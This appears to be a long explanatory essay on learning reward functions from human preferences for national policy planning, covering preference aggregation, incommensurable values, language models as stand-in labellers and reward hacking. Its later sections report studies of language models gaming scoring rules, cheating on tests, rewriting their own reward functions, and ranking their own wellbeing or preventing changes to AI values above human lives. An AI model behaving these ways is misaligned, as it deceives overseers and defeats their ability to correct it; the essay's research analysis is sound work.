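The result also depends on how often researchers ask about each pair. If they ask about Rich and Healthy twice as often as about the other pairs, Rich takes the lead with 0.20 and Healthy falls to 0. Active learning, which chooses the questions to ask, could therefore change the winner without anyone intending it.

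Everyone in this example has a clear preference and answers carefully, yet the scores are close together, which normally means that people are nearly indifferent or careless. Researchers could avoid misleading scores by fitting a separate reward function to each group and reporting how each group ranks the plans. That would also show who loses under each plan.

Someone still has to choose a rule for combining the groups, and the choice affects the result. Cooper and colleagues scaled each person's utility curve so that everyone had equal influence, then combined the choices about society in two ways. Averaging the curves gave the equal-for-all level of 6.53 for Britain, while taking the median curve gave 5.69. Unlike the median, the average takes account of how strongly people feel.

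In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject adding up preferences as the goal. They want the people affected by each AI system to agree on standards for it, and they expect many systems with different purposes instead of one that serves humanity's combined preferences. Their approach works well where people can go their separate ways, but it helps less with a national plan, because the three groups must share one future. The groups might still agree on limits, such as a minimum income or a ban on jailing critics, and let a reward function rank only the plans within those limits.

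### When people can't rank two futures

A single reward function can also hide a conflict within one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be weighed on a common scale. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good, which they call a preferential gap.

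A small improvement to one plan can show whether a labeller finds two plans equally good or can't compare them. If she finds plans A and B exactly equal, adding one percentage point to A's income growth should make her choose A. If she still can't rank them, she didn't consider them equal in the first place. A forced choice hides this difference, because she may pick each plan about half the time in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model will then give them equal scores.

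Suppose a year of life expectancy is clearly worth more than 8 percentage points of income growth to her, and clearly less than 18, but she has no view on values in between. With a point of life satisfaction worth 40, as before, plan A is better if a year is worth less than 14. A model that uses the middle of her range, 13, will choose plan A based on a preference she doesn't have.

Governments trade health against income in every budget, but this doesn't show that the values are comparable, because a government that has to pass a budget will choose something even if neither option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. In Cooper and colleagues' study, which let people answer that they couldn't choose, 17% failed to complete at least one set of gambles. Some wanted more context, found it hard to decide for others, or were uncomfortable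 with choices about death. These reasons don't prove that the values have no common scale, since more information or time might have helped.

The most direct response is to let labellers say they have no preference. The screen should offer "equally good" and "I can't compare these" as separate answers, because only the first is evidence that the two rewards are close. In Graham and colleagues' survey, interviewers recorded "no preference" only when people volunteered it, so the results probably understate how many people had none, and they don't show which of the two answers those people meant. But tired labellers may use either answer to skip hard questions, which are often the most informative.

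Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest representations that leave gaps open, such as a range of utilities for each option or a separate score for each value. A system could then treat her range of 8 to 18 like the range left by conflicting question formats, and act only on rankings that hold across the whole range. For example, a version of plan A with 50% income growth instead of 60% would lose to plan B at every value in the range. But as the number of features grows, so does the number of uncertain exchange rates, and fewer plans will win at every combination of values.

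Researchers could instead ask only about small changes from the present, such as whether one more year of life expectancy is worth 5 points of income growth. People know the present, so they may find these trade-offs easier to judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system can have locally coherent preferences without a single utility function for everything, and that reward learning suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A government could carry out a plan in stages and ask people again before each stage.

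But local answers don't carry over to distant futures. On the utility curve with a ratio of 4, a point of life satisfaction is worth 2 units between 6 and 8, but 32 units between 2 and 4. A series of small, acceptable steps could also lead to a country that people would have rejected if they had seen it at the start. And some wishes concern the whole period, such as wanting a government to keep its promises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this wish is hard to express as a sum of rewards for single steps. If a government promises pensions in year one and must pay them in year thirty, labellers need to see the promise and the payment in the same summary.

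## Can a language model answer on people's behalf?

People take a long time to answer thousands of comparisons, and some of their answers are random. A language model costs far less and doesn't get tired. As a preliminary check, Abdel Haq and colleagues took three pairs of life stories and varied one story in each pair across 100 combinations of income and age at death. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between the two stories 50 times for each combination, which produced 15,000 choices.

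Language models may give sensible answers because they learn from novels, obituaries and online threads about career regret, which contain a great deal about what people value. But a model could learn from these texts which life sounds more pleasant without learning how much income people would give up for an extra year of life, and a reward function has to include that trade-off.

### The same stories, answered by GPT-5.4

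For their main test, Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs of stories that their survey respondents saw and told it to answer as an American adult. In one version it had to reply with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first. The survey's results weren't public yet, so the model couldn't have copied them.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
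|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Test-retest correlation | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated rate of inferring the majority's preference | – | 86% | 92% |
| Value of a longer life in income, compared with people's | – | 44% higher | 126% higher |

A correlation of 0.33 means that GPT-5.4 chose the same story as a random respondent 66% of the time, while two random respondents chose the same story 61% of the time.

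Much of this advantage comes from the model's steadier answers. If another person kept her own tastes but answered as steadily as GPT-5.4 without reasoning, her correlation with a random respondent would rise from 0.22 to 0.28. The remaining gap exists because the model's answers mostly match the majority's, while a random person is often in the minority.

To estimate how well the model infers the majority's preference, the researchers calculate what correlation a perfect judge of it would reach with the same amount of noise:

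0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 ≈ 0.38

Here 0.70 and 0.91 are the shares of people's and the model's answers that aren't random, and 0.59 is the average majority minus the average minority. The actual correlation of 0.33 is 86% of this maximum. In the researchers' formula, the model picks at random whenever it fails to infer the majority's preference, and half of those picks are right. Without its own noise, the model would therefore side with the majority in about 93% of pairs, or 96% with reasoning. These estimates are imprecise, because the standard errors on the 86% and the corresponding 92% with reasoning are about 12 points.

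Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of five people would predict the next person's choice about as well as GPT-5.4 does without reasoning. Matching GPT-5.4 with reasoning would take about nine. Using the model would avoid having to ask that many people, but a small panel could do the same job.

### Better predictions, worse exchange rates

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but worse at matching how they trade income against longevity. Without reasoning, its choices valued a longer life 44% more than people's choices did, a gap that could be due to chance. With reasoning, the gap was 126%, too large to be easily explained by chance. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most striking facts in a story, while people may make the tradeoff more intuitively. A labeller can predict most choices by following the feature that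 usually decides them, yet give that feature too much weight in close cases.

Errors of this size could change which plan a system picks. In the earlier examples, plan B overtook plan A when a year of life expectancy was worth 14 percentage points of income growth. Suppose people value a year at 10 points, so they prefer plan A. A model that overvalued years by the same percentages as GPT-5.4 would estimate 14.4 points without reasoning and 22.6 with it. A system using either estimate would pick plan B, though only barely with the first.

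The researchers also tested six older or smaller OpenAI models. GPT-4o mini's answers gave the lowest of the eight estimates of the value of a longer life, 72% below people's. The highest estimate was about eight times as large. GPT-4o came closest to people's value, at 5% below, but its answers were the least consistent. Nobody could have identified it as the most accurate model without the human survey.

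GPT-5.4 did better on the unvaried parts of the stories, such as family, career and hobbies. Abdel Haq and colleagues valued each of the 28 stories in units of income, and the values from the model's direct choices explained 84% of the variation in those from people's choices.

The order of the stories also influenced the model. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 had an order effect about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect was in the same direction as people's and 1.7 times as large. Researchers can ask each question in both orders and average the answers, which removes the overall bias toward the first or second story. But in a check with GPT-4o, swapping the stories changed the model's stated probability by about 11 points when it clearly favored one story and by about 28 when it was near 50%. Active learning selects close questions, so it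 would mostly use the ones where the order matters most.

### Losing the minority

A model that follows the majority will choose the more popular future in nearly every pair, so its answers don't show what the minority wants. For example, for the three groups who ranked the futures Rich, Healthy and Equal in different orders, a model that perfectly predicted the majority would always choose Rich over Healthy, Healthy over Equal, and Equal over Rich. The Bradley–Terry model would then give all three futures the same reward, and the data would no longer show how large each group is.

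Describing each person to GPT-5.4 changed its choices but didn't make them match that person's choices meaningfully better. Abdel Haq and colleagues first gave the model the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about their attitudes, such as how much a long life matters to them.

### The model's own preferences

If a prompt doesn't specify whose preferences to predict, the model may give its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models' own preferences in *Utility Engineering* by asking language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle. They then fitted a utility to each outcome and found that a single utility function explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

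To find exchange rates, the researchers varied the quantities in the outcomes, such as the number of lives in a given country, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. Two quantities are equally good when their curves give the same utility. By this method, *Utility Engineering* reports, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly. The method also revealed how GPT-4o discounts money over delays of up to five years. Its discount rate fell as the delay grew, much as people's did in Cropper and colleagues' surveys, so a system that used its answers could also end up cancelling its own long-term plans.

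Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played every citizen using profiles based on census data. Retraining raised the small model's agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. This shows that developers can change which preferences a model expresses, but not that the new preferences match those of real people.

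GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives may be a poor guide to how it would answer in other settings. Mazeika later wrote in an online discussion that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes and varied the task in which the question came up. The model was writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video blog, or had no stated task.

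The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, and the value of a human life in money varied by a factor of 1.89. Random error accounts for part of this, since five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rates were the same. Between two tasks, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video blog, and for none in the other tasks.

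Trhlik and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict anyone else's preferences, so a model that answers for a defined population might be more stable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) did study judgments about other people, such as models' estimates of how much a person would pay for an item. Someone who would pay $80 for a coat and $50 for a bag should also pay $30 to swap the bag for the coat. The models' estimates broke rules of this kind, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates.

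Like people, models seem more consistent when they choose between outcomes than when they name amounts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. This favours asking models for comparisons too, though a very consistent model can still have the wrong exchange rate between outcomes.

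### Voting for someone's long-term interests

Someone planning thirty years ahead might want a model to judge what will be good for people, not just predict what they would say. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model acting as a delegate, which votes as the person would, with one acting as a trustee, which votes for what it judges to be in the person's interest.

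The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted each voter's choice on a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", in some versions for each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α is the weight of each period relative to the one before. Suppose a "yes" scores 30 in the first period, 50 in the second and 60 in the other four, while a "no" scores 50 throughout. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 320 to 300. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by about 98 to 83.

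On policies where experts disagree, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default position, which is how it votes when it isn't representing a voter. Agreement with that position rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Across the four models in the study, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Votes changed much more for some groups than for others. On contested policies, the votes of Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time under the delegate and 62% under the trustee, while agreement fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic profiles. Votes also changed much more for profiles with incomes under $50,000 than for those above $100,000.

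Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, because long-term weighting generally moved votes towards the experts' view. Claude Sonnet moved 17 points towards it, though GPT-4o mini moved slightly away. But every model already agreed with the experts on these issues by default, so the experiment can't show whether the trustee was using good evidence about the voter's interests or simply voting its own opinion, whether or not experts agreed. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether the trustee had served them well.

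A trustee has to forecast what a policy will do and decide how much each effect matters to the voter, and its own views can influence both steps. Summaries already describe the outcomes, so a model comparing them would only have to predict people's values.

### Where a model can help

The evidence supports using models to draft questions. Before paying for a survey, researchers could have a model answer every version of the table for plans A and B, then look for rows that never affect the model's choice and wording that reverses it. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because real people will answer the final version.

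A model can also provide a first estimate of the weights, which researchers can use as a starting belief and correct with people's answers. They should not pool the model's answers with people's as if they were equal. If 10,000 answers from a model implied that a year of life is worth 23 points of income growth, and 500 answers from people implied 10, a simple average would be about 22. The starting belief should be uncertain enough for a few hundred human answers to change it substantially.

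Using a language model to flag odd answers is riskier. GPT-5.4 disagreed with about a third of people's choices between life stories, so it would flag far too many answers, including many that reflect a minority's real preferences. It would be safer to flag a person only when she disagrees with the model on many questions that are easy for the model, and then to ask her why instead of deleting her answers.

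Researchers need new human data to set the final exchange rates and to support any claim about what minorities want. Abdel Haq and colleagues' results cover American adults choosing a life for themselves. They don't show how well GPT-5.4 would predict choices in another country, or people's views on inequality and future generations. Researchers would have to ask people and the model the same questions about whole societies and compare the exchange rates, not just the share of matching choices. They would need to repeat this for each new model, because the OpenAI models differed so much. The survey would also have to be large, because even Abdel Haq and colleagues' human data were too noisy to check the model's value for good health.

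## What goes wrong when a system optimises the chosen indicators?

A reward function can predict people's choices well and still be a bad target, because the highest-scoring plan may owe its score to an error in the function. A system can then raise the measured reward by exploiting the function's gaps and errors instead of improving the intended outcome, which is usually called reward hacking.

### A good that nobody measures

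In an invented example, a government divides ten units of resources between two goods, x and y. The reward is x alone, but the true value to people is √x + √y, so each further unit of either good adds less value than the one before.

| x (measured) | y (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Raising x from 3 to 5 helps because the country started with too little of it. Every further unit does harm, but the reward keeps rising at the same rate. Anyone who checked on people's lives when x reached 5 would have found that they had improved, and would probably have let the system continue.

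A reward based only on x could fit people's choices almost perfectly. For example, if labellers compare regions that differ in wealth but all spend 30% of their resources on x, a region with more x also has more y, so x alone ranks the regions correctly. When the system raises x by taking resources away from y, more x no longer means more y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about optimising an incomplete reward. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The reward includes only some of these attributes. If a system optimising this reward settles on a final state, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value.

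This loss isn't always disastrous, but it can exceed any given amount when two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level we choose. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the first condition holds.

The square roots show why the second condition matters. Since y can't fall below zero, the true value never drops below 3.16. If the true value were ln x + ln y instead, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. With the square roots and a law guaranteeing at least 3 units of y, the system would stop at a true value of 4.38, the same as at the start.

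The theorem also assumes a fixed resource limit. A system that doubled the resources to 20 and spent them all on x would reach 4.47, slightly better than the start, though an even split would give 6.32. An incomplete reward can therefore leave people better off if the system creates enough new wealth. But money may not replace an omitted attribute such as freedom from corruption, which had the largest weight in Benjamin and Heffetz's policy votes.

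### Beyond the range of the questions

The labeller with the original weights gave plan A a reward of 2.1 and plan B a reward of 2.4. Suppose her weights came from questions in which income growth ran from 0% to 60%, and a system now finds plan C. Under this plan, income grows by 400% in thirty years (about 5.5% a year), life satisfaction falls by 2 points and life expectancy falls by 3 years. Its reward is

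R(C) = 0.02 × 400 − 1.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.1

Plan C wins easily. But her real value for income may follow a logarithm, with the first 60% of growth worth the same as before:

value of income growth = 2.55 × ln(final income / starting income)

Plan C is then worth 0.2, compared with 2.1 for plan A and 2.5 for plan B. Between 0% and 60%, the straight line and the logarithm never differ by more than 0.07, which changes the predicted chance of any answer by less than two percentage points. Even with the most informative question in that range, researchers would need about 3,000 answers to tell the two apart. They would have no reason to doubt the straight line, but a system optimising it would choose plan C, the worst of the three.

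A system that maximises a weighted sum is likely to choose such plans. If the weight on income is positive, extra income always adds to the reward, so the highest reward always lies at the limit of what the system can achieve. Researchers could ask labellers about a wider range of outcomes, but the range itself may change their answers, and few labellers can picture a country five times as rich as their own.

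### Growth on paper

An indicator can also rise when the thing it measures does not. Governments that want to look successful have a reason to exaggerate growth, and economists can check their figures against satellite images. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) presents a way to use night-time lights to improve growth estimates for countries with poor national accounts.

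Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time lights to look for manipulation of GDP figures. His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The same percentage increase in brightness went with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

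This evidence is indirect, because light and output might be related differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration. Martinez tested many of these, including differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity, and the gap remained. The gap was also larger when governments had more to gain from exaggerating. In a 2018 draft, Martinez gives years of low growth and the run-up to elections as examples. Differences in street lighting wouldn't explain why the gap was larger at those times.

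But democracies may overstate their growth too, in which case the 35% measures only how much more autocracies overstate theirs. In a CESifo working paper on over-reporting in democracies, Chan finds that overstating growth by about 1% is associated with a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intend to support the government.

Over thirty years, growth of 2% a year raises income by 81%, while an exaggerated rate of 2.7% would put the rise at 122%. With a weight of 0.02 per percentage point, the exaggeration adds about 0.8 to the reward, almost three times plan B's lead over plan A. A system with influence over the statistics office could gain that extra reward without producing anything. It wouldn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

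The lights work as a check partly because governments gain nothing by making their countries brighter at night. If the reward included brightness, a system could easily increase its reward by adding street lamps. Designers should therefore keep some indicators out of the reward and use them only for auditing.

### Faulty rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of these failures in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained systems on nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, then scored the behaviour with a "true" reward that was not used in training. They made the systems more or less capable by varying the size of the neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. EARS later used three of the same tasks.

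| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
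| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting instead of the game's score | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

Among these rewards, only one of the four with the right features but a wrong weight led to a fall, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too small an area. The researchers chose the nine faults themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence, but they suggest that designers should worry about which rows a summary contains at least as much as about the exact weights.

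In the traffic task with average speed as the reward, the system controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks merged the cars, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and never merged them. Suppose 20 cars average 20 metres a second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 19 can drive at 22, the average rises to 20.9, even though one car is stuck on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call the switch from merging to stopping a phase transition, because behaviour changes abruptly at a certain level of capability. A designer who tested only small networks and extended the trend would not have predicted it.

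Most of the faulty rewards looked sound by the usual check, which is their correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this over 30 trajectories from each system, and among the four tasks in this comparison, the correlation was negative only for average speed in traffic. In the other three tasks, the true reward fell even though the two rewards generally rose and fell together.

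Whether some of these systems behaved badly depends on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, and kept both critical cases and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward penalises strict rules when few people are visibly ill, though many voters might prefer the larger networks' policy. In the diabetes task, the faulty reward is based on the patient's health and the true one on monetary cost. The larger networks gave more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, uses the same simulator but treats health as the true aim and cost as the faulty one.

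### Do stronger models still do this?

The systems in these simulators were tiny by today's standards. Recent studies mostly test language models on programming tasks and games, where researchers can tell a real solution from a trick. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited faulty instructions or scoring rules in some of the study's eight environments. In four pairs of open models, using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason raised the rate of these exploits by 32% to 170%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

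However, more capable models don't always hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave programming models a specification and some visible tests, then ran hidden tests of uses that the specification implied. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The stronger models' scores fell less on the hidden tests, though every model's score fell somewhat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of tasks and never exploited a loophole, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited loopholes 13.9% of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, exploited them only 0.6% of the time. The survey draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons.

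These results are consistent with each other if a model needs some minimum ability to find a loophole and, above that minimum, its training matters more than its size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found such a minimum in one environment, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly ever hacked. Developers also seem able to reduce the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) observed attempted hacks on 18 of its 20 programming tasks, but concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the behaviour that users had reported in earlier ones. But a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's hacking in one kind of game didn't predict its hacking in others.

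Language models can even tamper with the reward itself, which is the closest parallel to a government that edits its growth figures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. In less than 1% of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. The review warns that such a training sequence may never arise naturally.

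Progress on programming tasks may not carry over to long-term plans. A strong programmer can earn the reward honestly, because code that meets the whole specification also passes the visible tests. But if a summary has no row for political freedom, even a very capable system earns nothing for protecting it. A language model might still recognise that people don't want the government to jail its critics. However, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple text worlds with hidden safety goals, and they often earned a high visible reward while failing those goals. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

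### Repairing a faulty reward

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill keep a person's imperfect reward function and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g

A system first trains on the original reward. The method then pairs its trajectories with trajectories from a reference, which can be a mediocre system that copies what people have done. A labeller picks the better trajectory in each pair, and a neural network learns the correction g from these choices. The system trains again on the repaired reward, and the cycle repeats.

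Many corrections to the reward could explain the same answers from the labeller, so the method favours small ones. Where the original reward already ranked two trajectories as she did, the method keeps the correction, g, close to zero. Where the rankings differed, it mainly lowers the reward of the trajectory she rejected and leaves the reward of the other unchanged. This suits cases where the original reward scores bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the usual fault.

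The simplest of the paper's four tasks shows why the reference matters. A robot has to water tomatoes, but the original reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. A rival method compares only trajectories from the system being trained. These all head for the sprinkler, so the answers favour the tomatoes on the way, and the robot never learns to water the rest. Learning a reward from scratch also failed at the 1,800-comparison stage, when the robot had learned that being at a tomato is good and stayed at one forever.

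After two corrections, reward repair did much better than every alternative on the tomato, pandemic and diabetes tasks, and matched the best one on traffic. It also beat the reference on all four. It still worked when the reference behaved at random, but on the tomato task it couldn't recover near-optimal behaviour from a random original reward. Longer training on the repaired reward didn't worsen results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but much longer training eventually did on the diabetes task. A repair that works at one level of optimisation may therefore fail at a higher one.

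A Bradley–Terry rule applied to the true reward generated all the answers. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the diabetes task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At half a minute per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take a person 52 hours. Noise could also be a problem, since performance in the tomato task got worse when the researchers doubled it. With that change, a pair that the labeller had judged correctly 90% of the time would be judged correctly only 75% of the time.

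The simulated labeller also had access to everything in the true reward, so in the pandemic task it could penalise the political cost that the original reward left out. A person reading a summary without a row for political cost couldn't do that. Reward repair from summaries could correct a wrong weight or a linear term that should be nonlinear, but correcting an omission would require adding rows for what was missing.

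### Keeping several sets of weights

A system could also keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best guess. In the earlier example, the weight on life satisfaction was equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. For these weights, plan C's reward is 6.1, 4.1 or 2.1, and plan B's is 1.8, 2.4 or 3.0.

The belief makes no difference if the system maximises the average reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the same sum with average weights. Plan C still wins by 4.1 to 2.4. A more cautious system that chooses the plan with the best worst case would also choose plan C, because plan C's lowest reward is 2.1 and plan B's is 1.8. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar approach when they propose training systems against a range of rewards.

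This kind of caution protects only against errors that the candidate rewards cover. If every candidate rises in a straight line with income, they may all overrate very high incomes, and if none includes political freedom, the system will not take it into account. Designers should therefore include candidates with different shapes as well as different weights. Adding the logarithm as a fourth candidate would cut plan C's lowest reward to 0.2, and the cautious system would then reject the plan.

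### Staying close to what is known

Another reply is to penalise a system for departing from behaviour that people already know:

maximise: reward − β × (departure from the reference)

A larger β keeps the system closer to the reference. In the example with ten units, a limit of two units on any change in x would stop the system at the best possible division, while a limit of four would let it continue until the value fell back to its starting level. Designers who can't measure y can't tell which of these effects their limit will have.

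A penalty also makes the system's performance depend on the quality of the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that when the reference is weak, a high β keeps the system mediocre, while a low β lets it exploit the reward again. For a country, the known policies are those that governments have tried, and a thirty-year plan is attractive largely because it might do better than those.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, which forbids the system from changing any attribute that the reward omits. Any increase in the reward then also increases the true value. With y fixed at 7, the system could raise x only by creating new resources, and two new units would lift the true value from 4.38 to 4.88. But the researchers concede that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect.

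People could instead watch for strange behaviour and step in. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new system's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector they highlight scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. People might also stop a new plan that looks strange because it is better.

### Asking about the winning plan

Labellers can also judge the plan that the system selects. Between plans B and C, the original weights predict that 15% of labellers will choose B, while the logarithm predicts 91%. A dozen answers would be enough to expose the mistake, whereas questions inside the old range would need thousands. Researchers could then refit the reward, rerun the search and ask labellers about the new top plan. This applies reward repair to summaries, and it directs questions to the plans where an error would do the most harm.

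Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that asking people repeated questions can keep a system acting in their interests. At each stage, people look at the current state and choose which attributes the reward should include, giving priority to those where a little more would help most for the resources it uses. In the example, one more unit of x is at first worth about 0.29 and one more unit of y about 0.19, so people would ask for x. At five units each, the two values are equal, and people would tell the system to stop. The proof requires the system to take small steps and waste nothing. If the system could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

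Labellers must also be able to see the unmeasured good, y, when they answer. If they saw only a table with the same rows as the reward, they would never see the loss of y. Labellers who judge a winning plan therefore need a fuller description than the one used to train the reward, including how the government would carry out the plan and who would be worse off. They should also be able to name what the description leaves out. If they do this before the plan begins, designers can add a row while the good still exists. Once the plan is under way, people who live with its effects can report losses that no forecast included, but some of those losses may be permanent.
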